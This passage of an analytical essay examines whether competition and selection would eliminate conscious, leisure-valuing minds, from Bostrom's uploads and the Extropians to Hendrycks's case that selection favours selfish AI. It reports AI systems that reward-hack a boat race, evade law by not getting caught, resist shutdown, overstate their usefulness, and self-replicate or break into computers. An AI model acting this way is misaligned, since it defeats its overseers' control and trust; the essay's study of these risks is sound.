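Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in a single voyage. Sandberg finds that whether one can depends largely on dust. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with distance, so a few spares are enough up to a certain distance, but no realistic number is enough beyond it. Nobody knows what that distance is for the best possible probe.

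The Locusts' advantage ends only if the race is also followed by peace. Hanson thinks conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up more resources than the oasis was worth, although long-range weapons might destroy one. Sandberg argues that defenders could make invasion pointless by destroying their own resources before an invader could take them, but he admits that this would not deter an invader who wanted something else. If defence is as easy as they suppose, each group keeps what it has claimed, and the Locusts gain nothing more by working harder.

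Ruth is less secure than a settler who owns a star, because she rents her computer and someone can outbid her for it any day. Her competitors are nearby, so cosmic distances do not protect her. If the competition never ends and she waits until it does to see her friends, she will never see them. She could stop competing only if she owned enough hardware to live on and could keep it.

The Eudaimonians could also lose the race because they have fewer resources, whatever their values. Sandberg calculates that if two groups from the same civilisation know each other's plans, the one with more resources can send equally heavy probes to the same destinations at a higher speed and arrive first everywhere, unless both have reached a physical speed limit. Wealth spent on leisure before the launch might therefore set the Eudaimonians back far more than the instruction aboard the probes. But a rich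 group that was almost as frugal as its rivals could still beat them.

### What it costs to stay conscious in the meantime

Leisure is easy to postpone, and consciousness can be postponed too if those who value it are willing to do without it during the race. An unconscious probe could carry instructions for creating conscious beings. Ruth could store a copy of herself and leave her business to an unconscious program set to wake her when the competition ends. Storage would cost very little, but most people would hesitate to switch themselves off for an unknown period and trust a program to switch them on again.

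If Ruth stays conscious, she must keep spending resources on consciousness throughout the race. The effect depends on whether agents are claiming unowned resources or taking them from one another. Suppose eudaemonic agents spend 1 per cent of their income on staying conscious and invest the rest, while their rivals invest everything. If the rivals' wealth grows at rate g, the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows at 0.99g, so the difference in growth rates, d, is only 0.01g. When the rivals have multiplied their wealth by a factor F, the odds have fallen by a factor of F^0.01. To bring odds of 99 to 1 down to even, F would have to be about 10^200.

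If consciousness took 1 per cent of their income, eudaemonic agents would keep their majority as long as there was still unclaimed matter for both types to expand into. Growing from one kilogram to all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would mean multiplying by about 10^53, which would lower that majority only to about 29 to 1. If consciousness took 10 per cent, the same growth would leave them outnumbered by about 2,000 to 1.

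Slower types do better in this calculation than on Hanson's frontier, where a seed that arrives slightly late gets nothing, but the calculation covers only growth into empty space. The takeover in fifteen months requires resources to keep changing hands, as when uploads rent hardware by the day and the less profitable ones lose their leases. A 1 per cent disadvantage could therefore ruin tenants while barely harming owners with secure property.

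### Whether values survive the wait

The Eudaimonians' instruction has no effect until the race is over, which may take 10 billion years. Until then, a probe with a garbled instruction would fly just as well as the others, so selection would not protect the instruction, just as it did not protect the unused genes of Lenski's bacteria. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes to preserve it.

Error-correcting codes do not prevent agents from changing their minds. A probe that can solve unforeseen problems for billions of years may also reconsider its purpose, and an agent that has done nothing but expand may no longer see a reason to stop. The builders could forbid such changes, but this might make their probe less adaptable than a Locust's. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a similar worry about the near future, that the planners with stable values that humans can build in time might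 be too inefficient to survive competition with other kinds of mind. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

Preserving values perfectly does not improve them. If selection treats patient agents alike whatever their aims, those who value happiness have no advantage over those who want to fill galaxies with copies of themselves. Christiano therefore has to ask what people today want for the distant future. He expects that, after reflection and bargaining, a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, as he would judge it, but probably not a thousand times worse. He says his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique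 of his essay, argues that even if people with our values gain disproportionate influence, it is unclear that they will make the future go well.

Christiano warns that nearly all resources might support automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He says such populations would have no selfish reason to change, so he does not rely on self-interest to keep the future conscious. He thinks most of the future's value would come from agents who deliberately set out to create it, even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the resources. In reply to the commenter, he granted that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, which his argument had not addressed. He put the chance that people would handle this above 50 per cent, but not as high as 90.

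## Selection among AI systems built by companies

The uploads in Bostrom's essay decide for themselves whether to make copies, but companies make that decision for the AI systems now on sale. A company trains a model, runs as many copies as customers will pay for, and withdraws it when something better is ready. Bostrom's argument applies to these systems only if companies and their customers select for much the same traits as competition among uploads would.

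AI models built by companies meet all the conditions for selection. They differ in design, training data, instructions and tools. A new model inherits much from older ones because its developers reuse code and methods, and often train it partly on text that earlier models wrote. Developers also borrow from their rivals, so a useful technique can spread across the industry within months. They discard versions that do badly in tests, buyers choose among those that reach the market, and regulators may ban some of them. Together, these groups want accuracy, low running costs, obedience and pleasant conversation. Few of them ask whether a model is conscious or enjoys its work, and nobody has a reliable way to find out.

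### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armies already subjects AI development to natural selection. He relies on the three conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, resemblance between earlier and later individuals, and differences in how fast variants spread. Google's Chrome browser meets the resemblance condition because each version is a revision of the last.

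Hendrycks supports this with an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is how many successors an individual has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the successors differ from the original. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more successors, and E is the average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made in producing successors.

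Suppose two chatbots have equally many users. One flatters them in 10 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. Because people enjoy flattery, a year later the second chatbot's successor has three times as many users as the first one's. The first term, which measures selection, is then 5 points, and with no other change the average would rise to 25 per cent. But if both companies also retrain their chatbots to flatter half as often, the second term is minus 12.5 points, and the average falls to 12.5 per cent despite the selection for flattery.

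Meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine which traits will become common. Hendrycks grants that the open question is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be intense because there will be many different AI systems, they will adapt quickly, and the companies and countries using them will be afraid of falling behind.

He predicts that the most influential systems will be selfish, by which he means that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one firm might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent would have more options and would usually earn more, so other firms would copy it. Systems could also spread by seeming more useful than they are, by making themselves awkward to switch off, or by acquiring power for their owners.

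Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. People could inspect the rules that Deep Blue followed, but deep learning replaced such rules with networks that learn on their own and that even their makers don't fully understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this isn't evidence that systems become more selfish, which is what he predicts.

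Hendrycks comes closest to Bostrom when he discusses what he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems can edit their own values, some may make themselves care only about spreading. He thinks those that care about anything else, such as beauty or pleasure, would be "far more likely to be outcompeted", until no value except fitness remained. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians are a counterexample, since they value happiness but postpone it in order to compete just as hard as the Locusts. Hendrycks needs to explain why systems that can rewrite their own values could not also plan ahead.

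Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy. Developers could train a system to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and use other networks to inspect a system's inner workings. AI systems and people could also form a "Leviathan", a coalition strong enough to restrain any single system that seeks power, though it would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined. He admits that each remedy has gaps and hopes that combining them will leave fewer. He also wants governments to regulate AI and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure itself.

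Hendrycks advises against building AI systems that can suffer or that would deserve rights, so that people remain free to switch them off. This avoids a great deal of possible cruelty as long as people stay in charge. But if the other safeguards fail and machines displace us anyway, following this advice will have made it more likely that the machines feel nothing, which is one of Bostrom's concerns.

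### The comparison with dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that spaniels do too. They think Hendrycks shifts from a minimal definition of natural selection to a narrower one, in which nobody guides the selection. Unguided selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. GPT-5 exists because its makers decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

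Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. They also think breeders don't need to understand what they are breeding. People improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The results of breeding were sometimes bad, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

They cite aviation and nuclear power to answer the worry that competition will force AI companies to neglect safety. Both industries became safer while companies competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Hendrycks also credits regulation for much of aviation's safety, but he notes that its rules were "written in blood", after accidents, and doubts that people can safely learn about advanced AI this way.

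Aviation is a poor guide to Bostrom's problem for another reason. Crashes are public, and customers care about them. If a new model lacked some conscious experience that its predecessor had, there would be no visible sign, and customers would get the same service at a lower price. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". Their argument gives some reassurance about aggression, which people can see and dislike, but very little about consciousness. A perfectly domesticated AI system would also have no leisure, because its owner bought it to work, so successful breeding could produce Bostrom's drudges.

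### How close AI is to running wild

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that the results could be disastrous if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this danger is near. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that the three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment with nobody in charge.

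They pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that research is moving towards the second kind. Zhang and colleagues described this system in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the offspring on tasks such as fixing software bugs. Agents that do well are more likely to have offspring. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests and so decided which agents had offspring, making this breeding.

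People who use a test to select AI systems do not always get what they want from it. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled, hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race, yet it scored more than agents that followed the course.

Müller and his co-authors also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only plays chess. An agent that deals with people, money and computer networks could use greater intelligence against its owners if it had a reason to, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

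A further objection is that developers aren't the only ones doing the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose makers have published it. Even if the makers select for docility, a social network may select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for whatever evades filters. Boudry accepts this but denies that it amounts to blind selection. Thousands of farmers with different tastes bred the medieval varieties of crops, he says, and tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive because addiction was profitable. This reply defends his definition but is less reassuring about the outcome, since Bostrom's scenarios don't require anyone to aim at the final result either. A firm that picks the cheapest adequate model every year can contribute to the disappearance of consciousness without intending to.

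In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is plausible, because a system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 100,000 uses without failing, yet would cause about 1,000 disasters in a billion uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They say that this ability did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

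Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell whether AI systems have begun to evolve by themselves. Regulators would check whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether its memories, code or instructions persist from one copy to the next, how these change, what determines which versions survive, and what the system can reach in the outside world. Developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry. The proposal is untested, but it would replace an argument about metaphors with measurable criteria. An agent that rewrites its own tools, passes them on and rents its own computers would meet every criterion, while an ordinary chatbot that forgets each conversation would fall well short.

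### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control while every AI system remained obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile machine. All three have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without human participation. Firms need workers, and workers have wages to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A culture needs people to make its songs and repeat its ideas.

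If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to use it, and one that holds back will fall behind. People keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of the leverage that made others respect them. Something similar happens in some oil-rich states, where the government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. The changes may also reinforce one another. Firms that employ hardly anyone can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can make those laws popular.

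This argument has the same structure as Bostrom's. Concern for human beings, like play or friendship, survives because it is useful, and may disappear when it stops being useful. But the two arguments are about different losses. If machines took over every institution and ignored human wishes, but had rich and happy conscious lives, Kulveit and colleagues would consider it a catastrophe, while Bostrom's eudaemonic agents would be flourishing. If people instead kept firm control of an economy in which unconscious machines did all the work, nobody would be disempowered, and it would not be Bostrom's uninhabited society either, because people would still be there to enjoy the wealth. Disempowerment could still lead to the loss of consciousness. If only people care whether their successors are conscious, a society that stops responding to people no longer has a reason to preserve consciousness.

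*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption does need defending, because voters who lose their jobs may demand a halt while their votes still count, and firms may struggle to pay for new data centres if their customers have no wages. Whether these pressures slow AI progress depends on timing, since they rely on the influence that people would be losing.

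### Seeming conscious

Buyers can observe whether an AI system seems conscious but not whether it is. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (August 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned that companies could soon build systems that seem convincingly conscious. He mainly fears that people will believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In a newspaper version that September, he called debates about whether AI can really be conscious "a distraction", because the illusion is what matters in the near term.

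The illusion could also affect which systems survive. In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), Suleyman imagines a system with a lasting memory and an apparent sense of self, and asks how its owner would feel about deleting it. Hendrycks similarly suggests that users of digital companions may resist switching them off even if they become dangerous. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT the following February. The protests show that users' attachment can keep a model in service longer, but they don't show that users thought it was conscious, since many simply preferred its style.

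Companies can also select against AI that seems conscious. Suleyman wants developers to build AI that is useful while "minimizing markers of consciousness", according to an extract on Simon Willison's blog. A company that took this advice would discard versions that talked about their feelings, while a company selling AI companions might keep them. Both would be selecting for what a system says, but a conscious system could learn to deny its experiences, and an unconscious one could learn from human writing to describe experiences it does not have.

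If the cheapest way to build an AI that seems conscious were to build one that is conscious, buyers who wanted convincing companions would preserve consciousness without meaning to. Language models make this doubtful, since they learned to talk fluently about feelings by predicting text, and several theories of consciousness imply that they are not conscious. AI systems could therefore continue to seem conscious even if competition had eliminated consciousness. In the society without conscious beings that Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children, this might make the absence of consciousness harder to notice.

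## Whether markets without central direction would protect valued lives

Boudry and Friederich credit both customers and regulators with making aviation safe. The Extropians wanted to do without regulators. They thought that people free to trade and experiment would protect whatever they valued. If they were right, eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake, would not need a singleton to protect them.

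### Order that nobody designed

The philosopher Max More helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. By the end of the 1990s a movement had grown up around it, and most of its members were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000).

Their case for free markets relied on the idea of spontaneous order, which arises when many separate parts follow certain rules, though nobody planned the result. The idea came mostly from Friedrich Hayek, as Eric Watt Forste told the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Hayek wanted to explain how people who know almost nothing about one another can coordinate their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* includes his 1945 example of tin becoming scarce. Manufacturers use less tin because its price rises, and they don't need to know whether a mine has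 closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, applied the idea of spontaneous order to the human future. His examples of such order include crystals, languages, living things and markets. He didn't think unplanned order was always better, since some tasks, such as writing a paper, need deliberate planning. But he thought a society should grow without a central plan, with planned organisations inside it. He argued that a central planner could never collect the knowledge a market uses, because much of it consists of skills people can't put into words and the economy changes before the statistics are ready.

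Max More concluded that governments should repeal laws against experimenting with transformative technologies. People could then alter their own bodies and minds as they wished, provided they left others free to do the same. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made spontaneous order the last of the extropian movement's five principles and rejected "central control by self-proclaimed experts". He also rejected what he called the Dr Pangloss variety of optimism, because people who expect progress without effort stop working for it.

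### What buyers and experimenters could protect

The case for leaving Bostrom's problem to the market begins with the fact that people pay for what they value. In 1991, More noted that intelligence and consciousness might not always go together, and that anyone who planned to upload would want to be sure of having both. A firm that could better assure customers of this would attract more of them. Ruth, the insurance assessor, could pay to keep her whole mind and her hour with friends, if she had enough money. The market would serve her without anyone having to make consciousness or friendship a goal for society.

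Another argument against central direction is that doing without it allows more experiment. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, recommends "social parallel processing", in which many groups try different solutions at the same time and individuals are free to leave. Suppose the experts' best guess about which kind of computer can support consciousness has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If a world government makes everyone use that design, there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone loses consciousness. If ten communities each choose a design, with the same chance of success and independent mistakes, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

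Letting communities experiment freely protects well against mistakes, but only if people notice them. A town whose bridges fall down can copy its neighbour's bridges, but a community that had lost consciousness might show no sign of it, and its neighbours might copy it because it produced more at a lower cost. Free experiment would work much better against misery, because miserable people can complain or move away.

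### More's second thoughts

More's list of spontaneous orders included biological evolution, the process Bostrom feared. If evolution can produce a plague, an order isn't good merely because nobody planned it. In July 1996 a member of the mailing list explained the principle to mean that repeated competition tends to produce an order that is "good" in some sense. Goertzel objected that this defined "good" as whatever state a society tends to settle into. He wanted an independent definition of good and a reason to think that such states would meet it.

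Barry (1982), a scholar of Hayek's tradition, had observed the same mistake. He wrote in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* that some writers regard institutions as functional merely because they have survived. He did not find this belief in Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, to which Hayek belonged.

In August 1996, Max More accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that spontaneous processes can produce results hostile to spontaneous order, such as governments. He also worried that the principle might imply that Extropians liked all spontaneous orders, and decided to drop it. In the 1998 version he replaced it with "Open Society", which stands for free speech, experiment, decentralised power and the rule of law. This is an improvement because it identifies conditions that people can defend. However, competition in an open society could still favour agents who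 have no interest in keeping it open.

### The dispute of 1998

In July 1998, members of the list argued about whether selection would apply to superintelligences. One member wasn't sure that Darwin's theory would still hold for them, and doubted that humans could sensibly speculate about it. Hanson asked whether a forecast he made now about 2098 would really be no more accurate than one an ancestor had made in 1898. Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that butterflies know nothing of human thoughts, yet survive by treating people as a possible threat. He suggested that people might similarly use the principles of selection to predict a few things about minds far beyond their own.

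Another member, Dan C., objected that a superintelligence would control its own motivations, and so need not want whatever selection favours. Hanson answered that human cultures have had a lot of control over their motivations for thousands of years, because they can choose what to teach their young, yet selection has still had "a big effect on which cultures we now see". The Shakers, a Christian sect that chose celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost died out, while the Hutterites, who chose large families, have multiplied. Hanson added that his argument needed only some of our descendants to want to expand, with some variety in their strategies.

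In November the members discussed whether that variety would last. Finney had described computer simulations of evolution in which trivial strategies took over until the programmers added special rules. In *Delicate complexity?*, Bostrom (1998) remarked that people adjust such simulations until something interesting happens, and so may overestimate the chance of a complex future. He thought Sandberg and Hanson, and perhaps More, believed in "lots of checks and balances in the nature of things". On this view, tradeoffs and diminishing returns ensure that many strategies can always coexist. Yudkowsky, and to some extent Bostrom himself, thought posthuman society might be more brittle and could easily end up in a simple state.

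Yudkowsky replied that life can evolve only in the rare places where opposing forces balance, so living things see the universe as more balanced than it is. This is another observation selection effect, and a good reason to distrust the feeling that balance is natural. But we can't infer from it what will replace the balance, and Yudkowsky predicted only that posthuman society would be either maximally complex or maximally simple.

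Hanson (1998) replied in December that Bostrom had not captured his opinion well. He wasn't sure how much complexity would last, but he expected a good deal to survive because the world is already very complex and he foresaw no change sudden enough to eliminate it. He also thought "legacy capital" would encourage newcomers to stay compatible with what already existed, as new software often opens old files.

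Hanson may well have been right about complexity, but this would not protect the consciousness and leisure that Bostrom wrote about in 2004. Compatibility preserves the ways in which agents deal with one another, but an unconscious rival could exchange exactly the same messages as a conscious agent. Diminishing returns preserve a variety of trades, because the first person to offer a service usually earns more than the hundredth, but an agent that does nothing but work can take up a rare trade as easily as a common one.

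### Satisfying preferences and selecting them

In May 2001, Sandberg said on the list that the future of the biosphere would in most cases depend on human values, not natural evolution. Hanson doubted this, at least if Sandberg meant the values of people alive today. He argued that if uncontrolled evolution selects our descendants' values, and those values determine what happens to the biosphere, then evolution ultimately determines it.

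Markets satisfy the preferences of whoever holds resources, in proportion to what they can spend. Goertzel recalls an Extropian friend saying, only half in jest, that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate. Markets also don't guarantee that people with the same preferences will hold the resources later. In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately proved that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off, but their proofs take the people and their preferences as given.

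Suppose all wealth earns 5 per cent a year and music lovers own nine-tenths of it. They spend a tenth of their income on music and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 4.5 per cent a year. Everyone else reinvests all their income. At first, musicians receive 9 per cent of all income. After about 920 years, the music lovers own a tenth of the wealth and musicians receive 1 per cent of all income. Nobody has cheated or made a bad bargain, and the market has always supplied as much music as people would pay for.

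An Extropian could reply that the music lovers are far richer than when they started and chose to spend the money. Both points are true, and they are a good answer to anyone who claims that the market has wronged the music lovers. But anyone who wanted most of the future to contain music still has not got that.

### Three ways the invisible hand could fail

Adam Smith wrote of an "invisible hand" that leads people to benefit others while seeking their own gain. Bostrom gave three reasons it might fail to protect eudaemonic agents, even if they began with plenty of money.

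The first is that others may steal their property or bend the laws that protect it. In 1991, More said that a market depends on a legal system and a culture that respect property. He expected long lives to make people more honest, because experiments with repeated games suggest that players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Suppose robbing a group of eudaemonic owners would bring in 30, while trading with them brings in 1 a year. Somebody who expects to live another century would make more by trading, which would bring in 100. But if the owners live on their investments and sell little that others want, trade with them may bring in only 0.1 a year, or 10 in a century, which is less than robbery would. Other traders could boycott the robber, but they would have little reason to unless they cared about the victims or feared being next.

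Bostrom's second reason is that values may drift from one generation to the next. If 2 per cent of eudaemonic wealth passes in each generation to heirs who don't share their predecessors' values, and none comes back, only 13 per cent remains after a hundred generations. Such drift would also ruin Shulman's plan of deferring enjoyment until the race for resources is over. Values could drift both ways. If 1 per cent of everyone else's wealth also passed to eudaemonic heirs in each generation, the eudaemonic share would settle at a third. But that requires drudges, or agents with no experiences at all, to produce heirs who want a different kind of life, and it's not obvious why they would.

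The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Ruth's hour with her friends is a private good, because she pays for it and enjoys it. If she gives money to keep eudaemonic communities going, everyone who wants the future to contain such communities benefits, including those who gave nothing.

Suppose a million people want others to have a certain kind of future, and each gift of 10 towards it brings every one of them a benefit worth 0.0001. Together they gain 100 from each gift, but the giver herself gains only 0.0001. If everyone gave, each would pay 10 and receive 100. Yet whatever the others do, each is 9.9999 better off keeping her money, so if they all care only about their own gain, nobody gives. More's argument that people will pay for what they value therefore works for their own lives but not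 for the future they hope others will have.

People are not entirely selfish. In this example, someone who cares a tenth as much about a stranger's gain as about her own would think the gift just worth making. But it would leave her 10 poorer than a neighbour who gave nothing, and under competition such differences add up. Generous people could pay for the public good for a while and become rarer as a result.

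Libertarians were familiar with this problem. David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* was recommended to Extropians by More, called national defence "the hard problem" for the same reason. One voluntary solution is a contract that binds nobody unless everybody signs. Each of the million has reason to sign, since refusing would save her 10 and cost her 100. But a single eccentric could block the agreement, or demand a large payment for signing. If 900,000 signatures were enough, everyone would prefer to be one of the 100,000 who benefit without paying. A government could tax them all instead. Friedman conceded that if no voluntary method could defend a country, he would not try to abolish that last piece of the state.

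A central authority would not necessarily do better. It would have to find out which minds were conscious, which is as hard for a government as for a customer, and it might abuse its power.

Still, some people who had shared the Extropians' politics changed their minds. Wilson told SL4 in 2004 that he and several other "singularitarians", who hoped to bring about superhuman intelligence safely, had seen their libertarian ideals "gutted by the realities of posthuman existence". He also warned Hagen that minds which freely remade themselves as Hagen proposed would ultimately fill the universe with selfish replicators. Brian Atkins, who had founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, wanted central control because he feared a sudden catastrophe, which Bostrom's essay sets aside, rather than slow displacement. He wrote in a mailing-list debate in 2001 that he did not want to spend his life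 guarding against everyone who couldn't be trusted with advanced technology, and asked what stable state there could be besides total death and a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would police everybody.

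## Why steering evolution was said to need a singleton

Bostrom reached a conclusion similar to Atkins's by asking how anyone could prevent the slow displacement of eudaemonic agents. People could try to stop fitness-maximising agents, which give up whatever does not help them spread, from coming into existence. Or they could let such agents exist but arrange society so that eudaemonic agents do better. He thought the first plan would fail, and that the second would last only if a single agency carried it out everywhere.

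### Stopping the wrong agents from appearing

The first plan looks easier for software than for animals, because uploads that check their copies for errors do not mutate at random. If copying errors were the only source of change, a population of eudaemonic uploads could stay eudaemonic indefinitely.

But minds also change as they live and work. Ruth, the insurance assessor, learns from every claim, and after twenty years she may care more about her job and less about her friends. She may buy an enhancement that improves her memory and happens to make her less sociable. If she exchanges modules with other uploads, the resulting mind may want things that none of them wanted before. An upload could prevent all such changes only if it stopped learning, and then it could hardly keep a job.

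Some people already have the preferences that this plan is meant to keep out. Someone like Hagen could become a fitness-maximising agent, or something close to one, even if the copying introduced no errors.

The plan would also have to work almost every time. Suppose there are a billion uploads, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of becoming a fitness-maximising agent on any given day. On average, one will appear every thousand days, and if it can copy itself freely, one is enough to defeat the plan. A police force might catch it in time, but only if the police could inspect every mind in the world and stop any of them from copying itself. A police force with that much power would already be close to a singleton.

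### Changing which agents do best

The second plan is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which traits spread. This rule depends partly on nature and partly on institutions. For example, honest shopkeepers do better where the police catch thieves.

Bostrom suggests that a government could tax uploads that outsource too much of their minds and give the money to those who stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. Suppose a computer costs 90 a day to run. Ruth, an upload, earns 92 a day because she spends an hour with her friends, while a rival who never stops working earns 100. After paying for hardware, Ruth has 2 a day to spend on making copies and the rival has 10. If there are equally many of each type, a tax of 4 on every rival pays for a subsidy of 4 to everyone like Ruth. Each then has 6 left, so neither type grows faster than the other. With a slightly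 higher tax and subsidy, Ruth's type would grow faster.

The policy changes who wins inside the country, but Ruth's hour with her friends still doesn't produce anything the country can sell. If everyone worked like the rival, the country would have 10 a day per computer to invest. With equal numbers of both types it has 6, and if the policy works so well that everyone lives like Ruth, it has 2. The country therefore grows more slowly the better the policy works. Voluntary gifts would have the same effect, even if people gave enough.

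### Selection among the powers

A country that could ignore its neighbours might accept slower growth. Bostrom argues that a country in a world of many powers can't ignore them, because selection also acts among the powers themselves. The government has protected Ruth from rivals at home, but the country is now at the same disadvantage abroad, because it spends resources on something that does not help it compete and other countries don't.

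Suppose two blocs start with equal economies. One grows at 5 per cent a year, and the other, which pays for eudaemonic lives, grows at 3 per cent. By the formula used earlier for rival types of upload, the slower bloc's economy is half the size of the other's after about 35 years, a tenth after about 115, and only 1 per cent of the combined total after about 230. By then the slower bloc's economy has grown about a thousandfold, so its citizens may feel that the policy has been a great success. But the other bloc's economy has grown nearly a hundred thousandfold and is now 99 times as large, so the citizens of the slower bloc can keep their way of life only if the larger one leaves them alone.

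An agreement among most of the powers would delay this but not prevent it. If nineteen of twenty equal powers protected eudaemonic lives and grew at 3 per cent, the twentieth, growing at 5 per cent, would be as large as all the others combined in under 150 years. After about 380 years, the nineteen would together hold 1 per cent of the total. They could avoid this by forcing the twentieth to join them while it was still small, but then they would be a single authority over the world.

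The example assumes that protecting good lives lowers annual growth by two percentage points. If it lowered growth by only a tenth of a point, and two blocs started out equal, the one that protected good lives would take about 4,600 years to fall to 1 per cent. If happier citizens invented more, that bloc might not fall behind at all. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on his earlier premise that the fittest agents are not eudaemonic. But where that premise is true, a country can reduce the lost growth only by protecting fewer people or protecting them less.

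Powers may also abandon such policies long before their rivals overtake them. Suppose the slower bloc feels safe as long as its economy is at least half the size of the other's. It could pay for eudaemonic lives for 35 years, then abandon the policy and grow as fast as its rival, but it would remain half the rival's size. If it abandoned the policy at once, the two would stay equal. A government that expects to abandon the policy eventually therefore has a reason to do so now, unless it thinks 35 years of better lives are worth a permanently weaker position.

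The fear of falling behind was enough to end Japan's protected way of life without conquest, whether or not the old order was worth keeping. Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853, and they knew that Britain had defeated China a decade before. Within 25 years a new government had abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and was copying Western factories and armies.

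A power that sees itself falling behind could instead fight while it still has a chance of winning. Bostrom considers a war that ends in an alliance and calls this a detour, because it only delays the formation of a singleton. If members can leave the alliance, they will start competing again as soon as they benefit from leaving, and selection among them will resume. The alliance can therefore protect eudaemonic agents permanently only if its members cannot leave. Powers that have permanently committed to a common policy, and can enforce it on one another, form a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which is a singleton.

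This answer comes close to making the claim true by definition. If any arrangement that could protect eudaemonic agents everywhere and permanently counts as a singleton, then only a singleton could protect them that way. The claim still rules out protection by powers that remain free to compete, but it implies much less about what the protector would look like than a reader picturing a world government might suppose.

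### From the 1998 definition to the 2005 essay

Bostrom was thinking about a unified future before he had a word for it. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997, revised until September 1998), he proposed that civilisations like ours have only one or a few possible long-term courses, which he called tracks. As people gain power over the world and their own desires, the future depends increasingly on what the most influential agents fundamentally want. He illustrated this with two imaginary religions, one of which is bound to arise and dominate the culture. The winner secures its position with drugs and implanted electrodes, then gradually fills the cosmos with giant centrifuges that rotate inscriptions of praise to its god.

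The essay also lists some basic values that might win, including pleasure, consciousness and "maximal reproduction". Bostrom asks whether one could argue for maximal reproduction on Darwinian grounds if several value systems were competing, and refers to Hanson's essay on uploads. He did not pursue the question further at the time, but it became the subject of his essay on human evolution.

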